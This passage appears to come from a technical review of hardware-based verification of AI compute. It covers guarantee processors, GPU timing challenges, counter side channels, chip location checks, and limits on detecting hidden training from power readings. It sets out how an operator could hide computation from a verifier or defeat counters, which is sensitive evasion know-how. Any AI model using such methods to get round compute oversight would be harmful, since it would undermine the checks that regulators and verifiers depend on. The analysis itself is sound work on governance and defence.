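Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds a second, simpler processor to monitor the accelerator instead of relying on the accelerator to report on itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold one or more AI chips, all their memory, and a "guarantee processor" between the chips and the outside world. This processor would check compliance with the agreed rules locally and send out signed, encrypted results, so the verifier would not need to see the developer's code or data.

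Petrie and Aarne consider five sources of information: performance counters, the chip's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic and its power use. They prefer to combine several, because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. They consider power use hard to falsify without physically changing the equipment.

Their preferred design requires less trust in the accelerator. They would build the guarantee processor into the network interface, which connects an accelerator to the other servers in a cluster. All data moving between servers would pass through a component the verifier trusts. Amazon already uses its network hardware as a security boundary between customers, and operators can replace the network interface without replacing the accelerator. Counter readings would support the evidence from the network data.

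Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to be tamper-evident for verification, because an operator would struggle to open many enclosures without leaving traces. Random inspection strengthens this argument. If the operator had tampered with 1 percent of its enclosures, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, by the same calculation as for workload records. The inspector would still have to recognise the tampering. A rule about future use would require more, such as an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in.

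Secure enclosures already exist for small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard and knew of no public break of any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose securely because they draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

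Timing is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the major data centres planned for this decade. But they estimate that a version built into the accelerator would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in leading AI development. Even if work started in April 2025, this would happen at the end of 2028 at the earliest. They therefore favour parts that operators could add to existing machines, though an attacker could separate these from the chip more easily.

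The operator also has to trust the guarantee processor. A Chinese company would have good reason to worry that an American monitoring component could spy on it or shut it down. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have let its agencies listen to encrypted phone calls. It was never widely adopted, partly because of fears about privacy and security flaws. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing randomly selected chips with it. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each device and act on the majority result.

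### Challenges that need no trusted hardware

Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could learn without trusting the host computer or the GPU. They assume the operator may have modified the software on both, so the verifier ignores the GPU's reports about itself and relies on timing, as cache attacks do. It sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer, and measures how long the answer took. If other work is using the same parts of the chip, the answer should arrive late.

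They built four kinds of challenge.

| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Other use of the GPU's memory and general-purpose cores | Constant computation and power |
| Delay function | Carry out a long chain of steps, each of which needs the previous result | Other use of the general-purpose cores | Constant computation and power |
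| Matrix multiplication | Multiply very large matrices | Other use of the tensor units | Constant computation and power |
| Memory residency | Calculate a hash from data stored in the GPU's memory | Moving the data out of that memory | Most of the GPU's memory |

The time taken to solve a single proof of work reveals little about the GPU's speed, because solving it is partly luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. The average of *n* solving times therefore has a typical relative error of 1/√*n*, or about 6 percent for the 300 puzzles in one of the experiments. To detect a small slowdown, a verifier has to keep the GPU solving puzzles for some time. The delay function's times vary much less, since every attempt takes the same number of steps.

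The verifier can check the answer to the matrix challenge with little computation. The GPU multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns the product *C*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, *x*, and checks whether *A*(*Bx*) equals *Cx*, allowing for rounding. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, so it passes five at most once in 32 attempts. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five checks need about 1/2,000 as much arithmetic as the multiplication itself.

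In the experiments, the first three challenges slowed down when a language model ran on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Monfared and colleagues tested the proof of work and the delay function on a T4, a small data-centre GPU, and the other two challenges on an H100.

The memory challenge gave the clearest result. The verifier first fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data that cannot be compressed. It then sends nonces at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart, and the GPU must hash each one with the stored data. The GPU reads its own memory much faster than the host computer's, so moving the data to the host delays the answer. Over 550 measurements, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds and were easy to tell apart. When a model with 72 billion weights ran on the same H100, part of the test data spilled into the host's memory,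 and the delay revealed it.

Cankaya suggests this kind of test to limit the memory available for a secret model. It adds almost nothing to the GPU's power use and hardly slows other work that still fits in memory. But a company serving a large model needs that memory for its weights, so the test suits a GPU that the operator declares idle or lightly used and is much less practical for the busy cluster in the serving example.

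The other three challenges have a similar limitation. They can show that something is competing for the GPU, but a busy serving cluster is supposed to be doing other work. The competing programs in the experiments were language models running inference, so the results don't show that a verifier could use the delay to tell inference from training.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They set no threshold for when an answer is suspiciously late, and they report no detection or false-positive rates. Their method for identifying the hardware can distinguish between GPU models, but not between two GPUs of the same model. They accept this limitation, but it would matter to a verifier who needs to know which particular chip answered.

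### Counters and confidentiality

More accurate readings can also be more useful to a spy. In CounterSEVeillance, Gast and colleagues showed that the owner of a host computer could use performance counters to recover secrets, including cryptographic keys, from virtual machines protected by AMD's confidential computing.

Intel's processors stop the host from counting events inside a TEE, while AMD's let the host keep counting, which helped cloud companies manage their machines but also made the attack possible. SecurityWeek reported that AMD planned to protect the counters in its products from Zen 5 onward. *UncoreBleed*, presented at a security conference in 2026, shows that Intel's approach also leaves gaps, because some counters outside the processor cores still leak secrets from SGX, Intel's older TEE.

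Hiding the counters from the host prevents it from using them to detect an attack that starts inside the protected area. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for CPUs. The processor would hide the exact counts from the host and update the host's copy only after the protected program had executed about a million instructions. It would also add random variation to the reported counts, keeping each within 1,024 of the true count.

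Weissteiner and colleagues calculate how difficult this would make spying. Suppose a secret determines whether one extra event occurs. With their recommended settings, that event changes the probability that the reported count rises by at most 0.31 percentage points. Detecting it is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.31 percent of the time. The number of attempts required is approximately

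*n* = (1.28/*d*)²,

where *d* is the difference in probability and 1.28 corresponds to a confidence of 81 percent. With *d* = 0.0031, this comes to about 170,000 attempts, close to their more exact figure of 166,077. One attack on a cryptographic key would take more than two years instead of seven minutes.

Large changes would remain visible despite the added variation. One published method for finding overloaded machines looks for at least 1,500 cache misses per millisecond, or 75,000 in 50 milliseconds. The added variation could change the difference between two readings by at most 2,048, less than 3 percent of that total. A verifier looking for a large training run could probably tolerate such errors, since it doesn't need to detect single events.

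The compromise would give less protection to a company that wants to hide the design of its model. Weissteiner and colleagues say that their defence may give no protection when a secret changes a count by thousands, and the width of a neural network's layers changes the counts by far more than that. They also designed the defence for CPUs and have not built it. They estimate that it would slow switching between the protected program and the host by less than 0.1 percent on AMD processors, but nobody has made a similar estimate for GPUs.

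NVIDIA restricts its detailed counters more simply. By default, its drivers let only administrators read the profiling counters, according to Kambli, in *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a guide that the cloud company Crusoe updated in March 2026. An administrator can open the counters to other users or, as NVIDIA explains, run the program under study with administrator rights. The restriction protects tenants from one another but doesn't help an outside verifier, because the administrator works for the operator, who can read everything and decides what the verifier may read.

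Confidential computing complicates this further because it is designed to hide a customer's work from the host. Monfared and colleagues write that NVIDIA's version gives telemetry some basic protection but does not guarantee a proper account of how much of the GPU a program uses. Petrie and Aarne write that the version they examined also stops other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, so NVIDIA might have to change it to let a separate guarantee processor read that memory. An agreement that relied on both confidential computing and counters would have to specify which readings the verifier can still access.

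### Checking where a chip is

NVIDIA already has a verification tool in wide use, though for a narrower purpose. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US Commerce Department. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, to help combat smuggling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement.

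NVIDIA's tool estimates a GPU's location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). EconoTimes describes the tool as software that the cloud company installs, but the headline of Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) describes it as "hardware-level". The difference matters because software on the cloud company's machines needs some protection from tampering by that company. The US government also has to trust NVIDIA, which makes both the chips and the tool. NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites, so the tool is not the only check.

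Location is easier to verify than workload because the speed of light limits how far away a chip can be. In the general method O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from within 150 kilometres. Slow connections make the estimate less precise, but a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a warning. Several servers can narrow down the location.

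The method still depends on the owner being unable to copy the chip's private key to another device. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to establish which country a chip is in, except near a border.

No comparable limit applies to readings about a workload. A quick, correctly signed reply shows that a particular chip is nearby, but not whether it spent the previous hour on training or inference. To establish that, the verifier needs a trustworthy record of the whole hour, which requires a protected route from the counters that current GPUs don't have. NVIDIA accordingly presents Fleet Intelligence in its announcement as a way to check which chips a customer has and where they are.

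Lawmakers have focused on the same questions. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to require location verification for advanced chips that American companies export. In its announcement, NVIDIA supports separate legislation that would give the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips a basis in statute. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that those rules particularly affect business in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

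## How much hidden computation an ordinary power reading leaves room for

Even if the verifier of the serving cluster received a power reading that nobody could falsify, it would know only how much energy the chips used. To find out whether they did undeclared work, it would have to convert that energy into an amount of computation, and the conversion is uncertain because some operations take far more energy than others.

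Kimpson and colleagues derived a formula for the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, and measured its inputs on the A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

A single operation uses on the order of a picojoule, or a trillionth of a joule. If a GPU uses 1,000 joules on arithmetic, a power meter gives the same total whether the GPU did 500 trillion operations at 2 picojoules each or 1,000 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

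Transistors use energy when they switch, so the energy per operation depends on how much circuitry switches and at what voltage. Clock speed alone doesn't affect it, because a faster clock raises power and operations per second in the same proportion. Kimpson and colleagues identify four things that change the energy per operation.

| What varies | Why it changes the energy | Most expensive case divided by cheapest |
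|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need wider circuits | 13.5 |
| Values in the calculation | More transistors switch when successive values differ | 1.88 |
| Location of the data | Data from main memory passes through more circuitry than data from a cache | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Energy grows with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 (assumed) |

They measured the first three factors by multiplying fixed-size matrices in 60 combinations of format, values and location. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the three measured ranges together predicts a ratio of about 26, so format, values and location seem to affect energy use almost independently.

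Other measurements support this. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that an A100 does about twice as many operations per joule with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit floating-point numbers. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied large matrices on an A100, which drew 239 watts when all the entries in each matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random. The GPU was also about 4 percent slower with random entries, so each operation took roughly 74 percent more energy.

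Timing the work might not reveal such a difference. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues, in which altering the values changed a GPU's power draw by up to nearly 40 percent. In the main tests on an A100, the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond.

The effect of data location was probably small because the test multiplied large matrices. That takes a lot of arithmetic for every byte the GPU fetches, so fetching adds relatively little to the power draw. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work that depends mainly on memory. Generating text for a few users at a time is work of that kind, so the effect may be larger on the serving cluster.

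### An energy limit and a time limit

The formula measures hidden work against the GPU's capacity, which is the number of operations it could do in the observation period at its published top speed, using the number format of the declared work. It needs the following quantities:

- *h*, the share of the capacity that the declared work takes up;
- *β*, the largest amount of hidden work that fits the reading, as a multiple of the capacity;
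- *r*₁ and *r*₂, the lowest and highest energy that a declared operation might take;
- *r*₀, the lowest energy that a hidden operation might take;
- Δ*P*, the uncertainty in the GPU's overhead, meaning the power it draws apart from computing;
- *F*, the GPU's top speed in the declared format, in operations per second;
- *γ*, the top speed in the format of the hidden work divided by *F*.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate and that the verifier has separately confirmed, for example by recomputation, that the declared work ran.

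The energy limit comes from what the verifier has to accept as honest. It knows the number of declared operations but not the exact cost of each, so it can object only if the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used. That maximum has every declared operation costing *r*₂ and the overhead at its highest. If the declared operations in fact cost only *r*₁, each one leaves *r*₂ − *r*₁ unexplained, which is enough energy for

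*s* = (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*r*₀

hidden operations. If the overhead was also at its lowest, the difference allows further hidden work equal to

*b* = Δ*P*/(*r*₀ × *F*)

of the capacity. The energy limit is therefore *s*·*h* + *b*.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time available. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, leaving at most 1 − *h*. In that time the GPU can do hidden operations equal to (1 − *h*)·*γ* of its capacity. Both limits apply, so the smaller one counts:

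*β*(*h*) = min[*s*·*h* + *b*, (1 − *h*)·*γ*].

As the declared work increases, so does the uncertainty about its energy, and the first limit rises. The second falls because less time is left. The maximum is where they meet. Setting them equal gives

*h*\* = (*γ* − *b*)/(*s* + *γ*),

and putting this value back into either limit gives

*β*\* = *γ*(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + *γ*).

The operator decides how busy the GPU is, so a cautious verifier should plan for this maximum.

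### The figures for an A100

In the main example, the declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the verifier has some way to confirm this. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process twice as fast, so *γ* = 2. Kimpson and colleagues obtained the other inputs as follows:

1. **Declared work.** In the matrix tests, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.
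2. **Overhead.** They took 25 readings of the GPU without declared work, in states ranging from cold to just after a heavy job. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. With 5 percent added at each end for meter error, the range is 41.2 watts wide.
3. **Hidden work.** They added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured how much the energy rose. Each extra operation took about 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51.

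The estimate uses the rise in energy from the hidden work because an average over all operations would include power that the GPU draws anyway. That average was 0.26 to 0.39 picojoules higher and would have overstated the energy that hidden work uses.

The A100's published top speed for 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion operations a second. The inputs therefore give

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14,

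*b* = 41.2 watts/(0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26,

*β*\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16,

with the maximum at *h* ≈ 0.42. At that point the GPU does about 131 trillion declared operations a second. The table shows two explanations for the same power reading.

| Source of the power | Honest work at its most expensive | Cheapest declared work plus hidden work |
|---|---|---|
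| Declared operations | 287.5 W | 144.4 W |
| Overhead | 101.0 W | 59.8 W |
| Hidden operations | 0 W | 184.3 W |
| Total | 388.5 W | 388.5 W |

In the second explanation, the GPU does about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, nearly three for every declared one.

A value of *β* above one means that the power reading is consistent with more hidden operations than the GPU could do if it spent the whole period on declared work at top speed. This is physically possible because the GPU's capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and it can do twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time.

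If the hidden work has to use the declared 16-bit format, each hidden operation takes at least 0.76 picojoules, *γ* falls to 1, and the maximum is 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this the more realistic case for an operator who wants to train a leading model, because they don't regard 8-bit integers as workable for that.

The formula gives an upper bound that an operator may not be able to reach. Kimpson and colleagues reached 0.41 in a constructed test on another A100. They therefore place the true maximum between 0.41 and 1.16 for a verifier who knows only the energy and the declared format.

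### What further information is worth

A verifier could reduce the uncertainty by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. The table adds these conditions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, as Kimpson and colleagues do.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, *β*\* |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
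| The actual energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a measured language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Knowing the energy per operation of the declared work helps a verifier most. A verifier that runs the same work on its own A100 can measure this figure instead of allowing for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 or 3 percent, and Kimpson and colleagues allowed for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Increasing that allowance to 0.2, which they use to represent chips from different makers, would raise the maximum hidden computation from 0.34 to about 0.54.

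Running the work again helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, because clock speed determines the voltage, which affects how much energy every operation uses. Without the clock speed, *β*\* stays at about 1, hardly better than before. Kimpson and colleagues say it could come from a signed report from the chip, a facility-wide rule that fixes the clock, or an external sensor, but they consider none of these ready for use.

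The third row of the table shows an even larger proportional drop, almost fivefold, but it depends on an assumption about work that the verifier cannot observe. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. To measure a more useful computation, Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, on real text. The layer used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation for two different input shapes. These figures are a reasonable guide to the energy useful work requires, but other useful computations could require less.

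Uncertainty about the overhead accounts for most of the remaining 0.059. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, it would be about 0.030. Whether 0.059 is low enough depends on the size of the cluster. If 0.059 applied to each of 10,000 GPUs, the hidden work could equal the full capacity of 590 of them. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their formula to a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide the work among chips.

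### How firm the bound is

The result of 1.16 may be too high because it combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, and there may be no real schedule that achieves all three together. The calculation also uses published top speeds. With the speeds that the test programs reached, the result would be 0.91.

The figure of 1.16 may be too low because Kimpson and colleagues could not control the GPU's clock. The clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz during the matrix tests, whereas *EnergAIzer* (2026) describes power measurements on an A100 from 510 to 1,410 megahertz. The calculation also leaves out the factor of 1.5 for voltage, which is an estimate assuming a variation of about 10 percent either way. An operator free to change the clock might be able to vary energy use more widely, so 1.16 is an upper limit only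 for clock speeds close to those tested. The formula still sets an outer limit of *γ*, or 2 in this example, because hidden work has to fit into the available time.

All these figures are for the A100, and energy per operation could vary more widely on newer chips. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* reports that the advantage of 8-bit integers over 16-bit numbers in operations per joule was somewhat larger on the H800, a later NVIDIA chip, than on the A100. Newer chips also support shorter formats. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a recent consumer chip drew 16.75 watts with 4-bit numbers and 46 watts with 8-bit ones. These figures measure power, not energy per operation, but they are a reason to repeat the A100 experiments before applying the results to current hardware.

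### A perfectly honest counter has the same problem

Kimpson and colleagues had an external power meter in mind, but the bound would also apply to an energy counter inside the chip, because the derivation assumes a reading without error or tampering and the uncertainty arises when the verifier converts joules into operations. They took their own measurements from the A100's built-in energy counter, through NVML. An external meter would probably do slightly worse, because it also registers losses in the power supply and some of the power used for cooling.

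A protected route from the chip to the verifier would therefore not make the energy total more informative, but it could help by delivering other readings too. Management telemetry includes the clock speed, and without it, rerunning the declared work would not help the verifier much. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), users of NVIDIA and AMD chips can choose a clock frequency but cannot set the voltage directly. A trustworthy clock reading should therefore let the verifier work out the voltage from the chip's specifications.

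A trustworthy count of the operations would be better still, since it would make the conversion unnecessary. The secure meters that O'Gara and colleagues propose would provide one, but they would need new hardware.

### Whether training can hide its energy

The bound tests Rahman and Tajdari's argument that training's energy use cannot be hidden, because training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. The physical part of the argument holds up fairly well. On the A100, the 16-bit operation that used the most energy took about twice as much as the one that used the least. Even if training used only the lowest-energy operations and inference only the highest, training would take about one and a half times as much energy, because it does three times the arithmetic. This estimate leaves out overhead and assumes that both use 16-bit numbers.

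A verifier has only one energy total for everything the GPU did, and has to decide how much of it went to the declared work. At the energy per operation measured on the A100, the 140 billion operations that a 70-billion-weight model needs for each token take between 0.15 and 0.31 joules. Even with a trustworthy count of the tokens served, the verifier's estimate of the energy used to serve them would be uncertain by a factor of two. The total would include the energy used by a hidden training run, but the verifier could mistake that energy for energy used in serving.

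Rahman and Tajdari are therefore right that an operator cannot train without using the energy, but a verifier may not be able to recognise that energy in a total. The bound is a reason for caution about detector features that depend on the total, but not about those that depend on how power changes over time.

### Amount and type

The bound leaves room for more than a whole GPU's worth of hidden work, but it doesn't contradict the classifiers' high detection rates. Kimpson and colleagues asked how much computation took place and used only the total energy over a period. The classifiers use the shape of the signal during that period to try to tell what type of computation took place.

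Two jobs can use the same total energy in very different patterns. Rahman and Tajdari's detector separates training from inference without using the average power, so it does not need to convert energy into operations. Kimpson's signature check worked with a current probe that could not measure total energy. In the data-centre simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, inference had more power than training in the frequency range where the tracker searched, but training still stood out because its power was concentrated around one frequency.

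Recognising that a workload is training does not show how much computation it used. If the agreement permits training below a set amount of computation, the verifier still has to estimate how much was used, and the energy total gives only a loose limit.

A classifier can't distinguish extra inference with the declared model from the declared work, so the verifier can only look for an excess in the total. If the hidden requests use the same 16-bit format, they could use 0.66 of an A100's capacity in the worst case without being detected from an ordinary power reading.

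How the power draw changes over time might eventually help a verifier estimate the amount of computation as well. The bound lets the energy per operation change freely from one moment to the next, so the timing of the power draw adds no information about the total number of operations. In a real GPU, power can change only so fast, and the clock follows its own control rules. Kimpson and colleagues think that modelling these constraints could probably reduce the uncertainty, but they did not attempt it.
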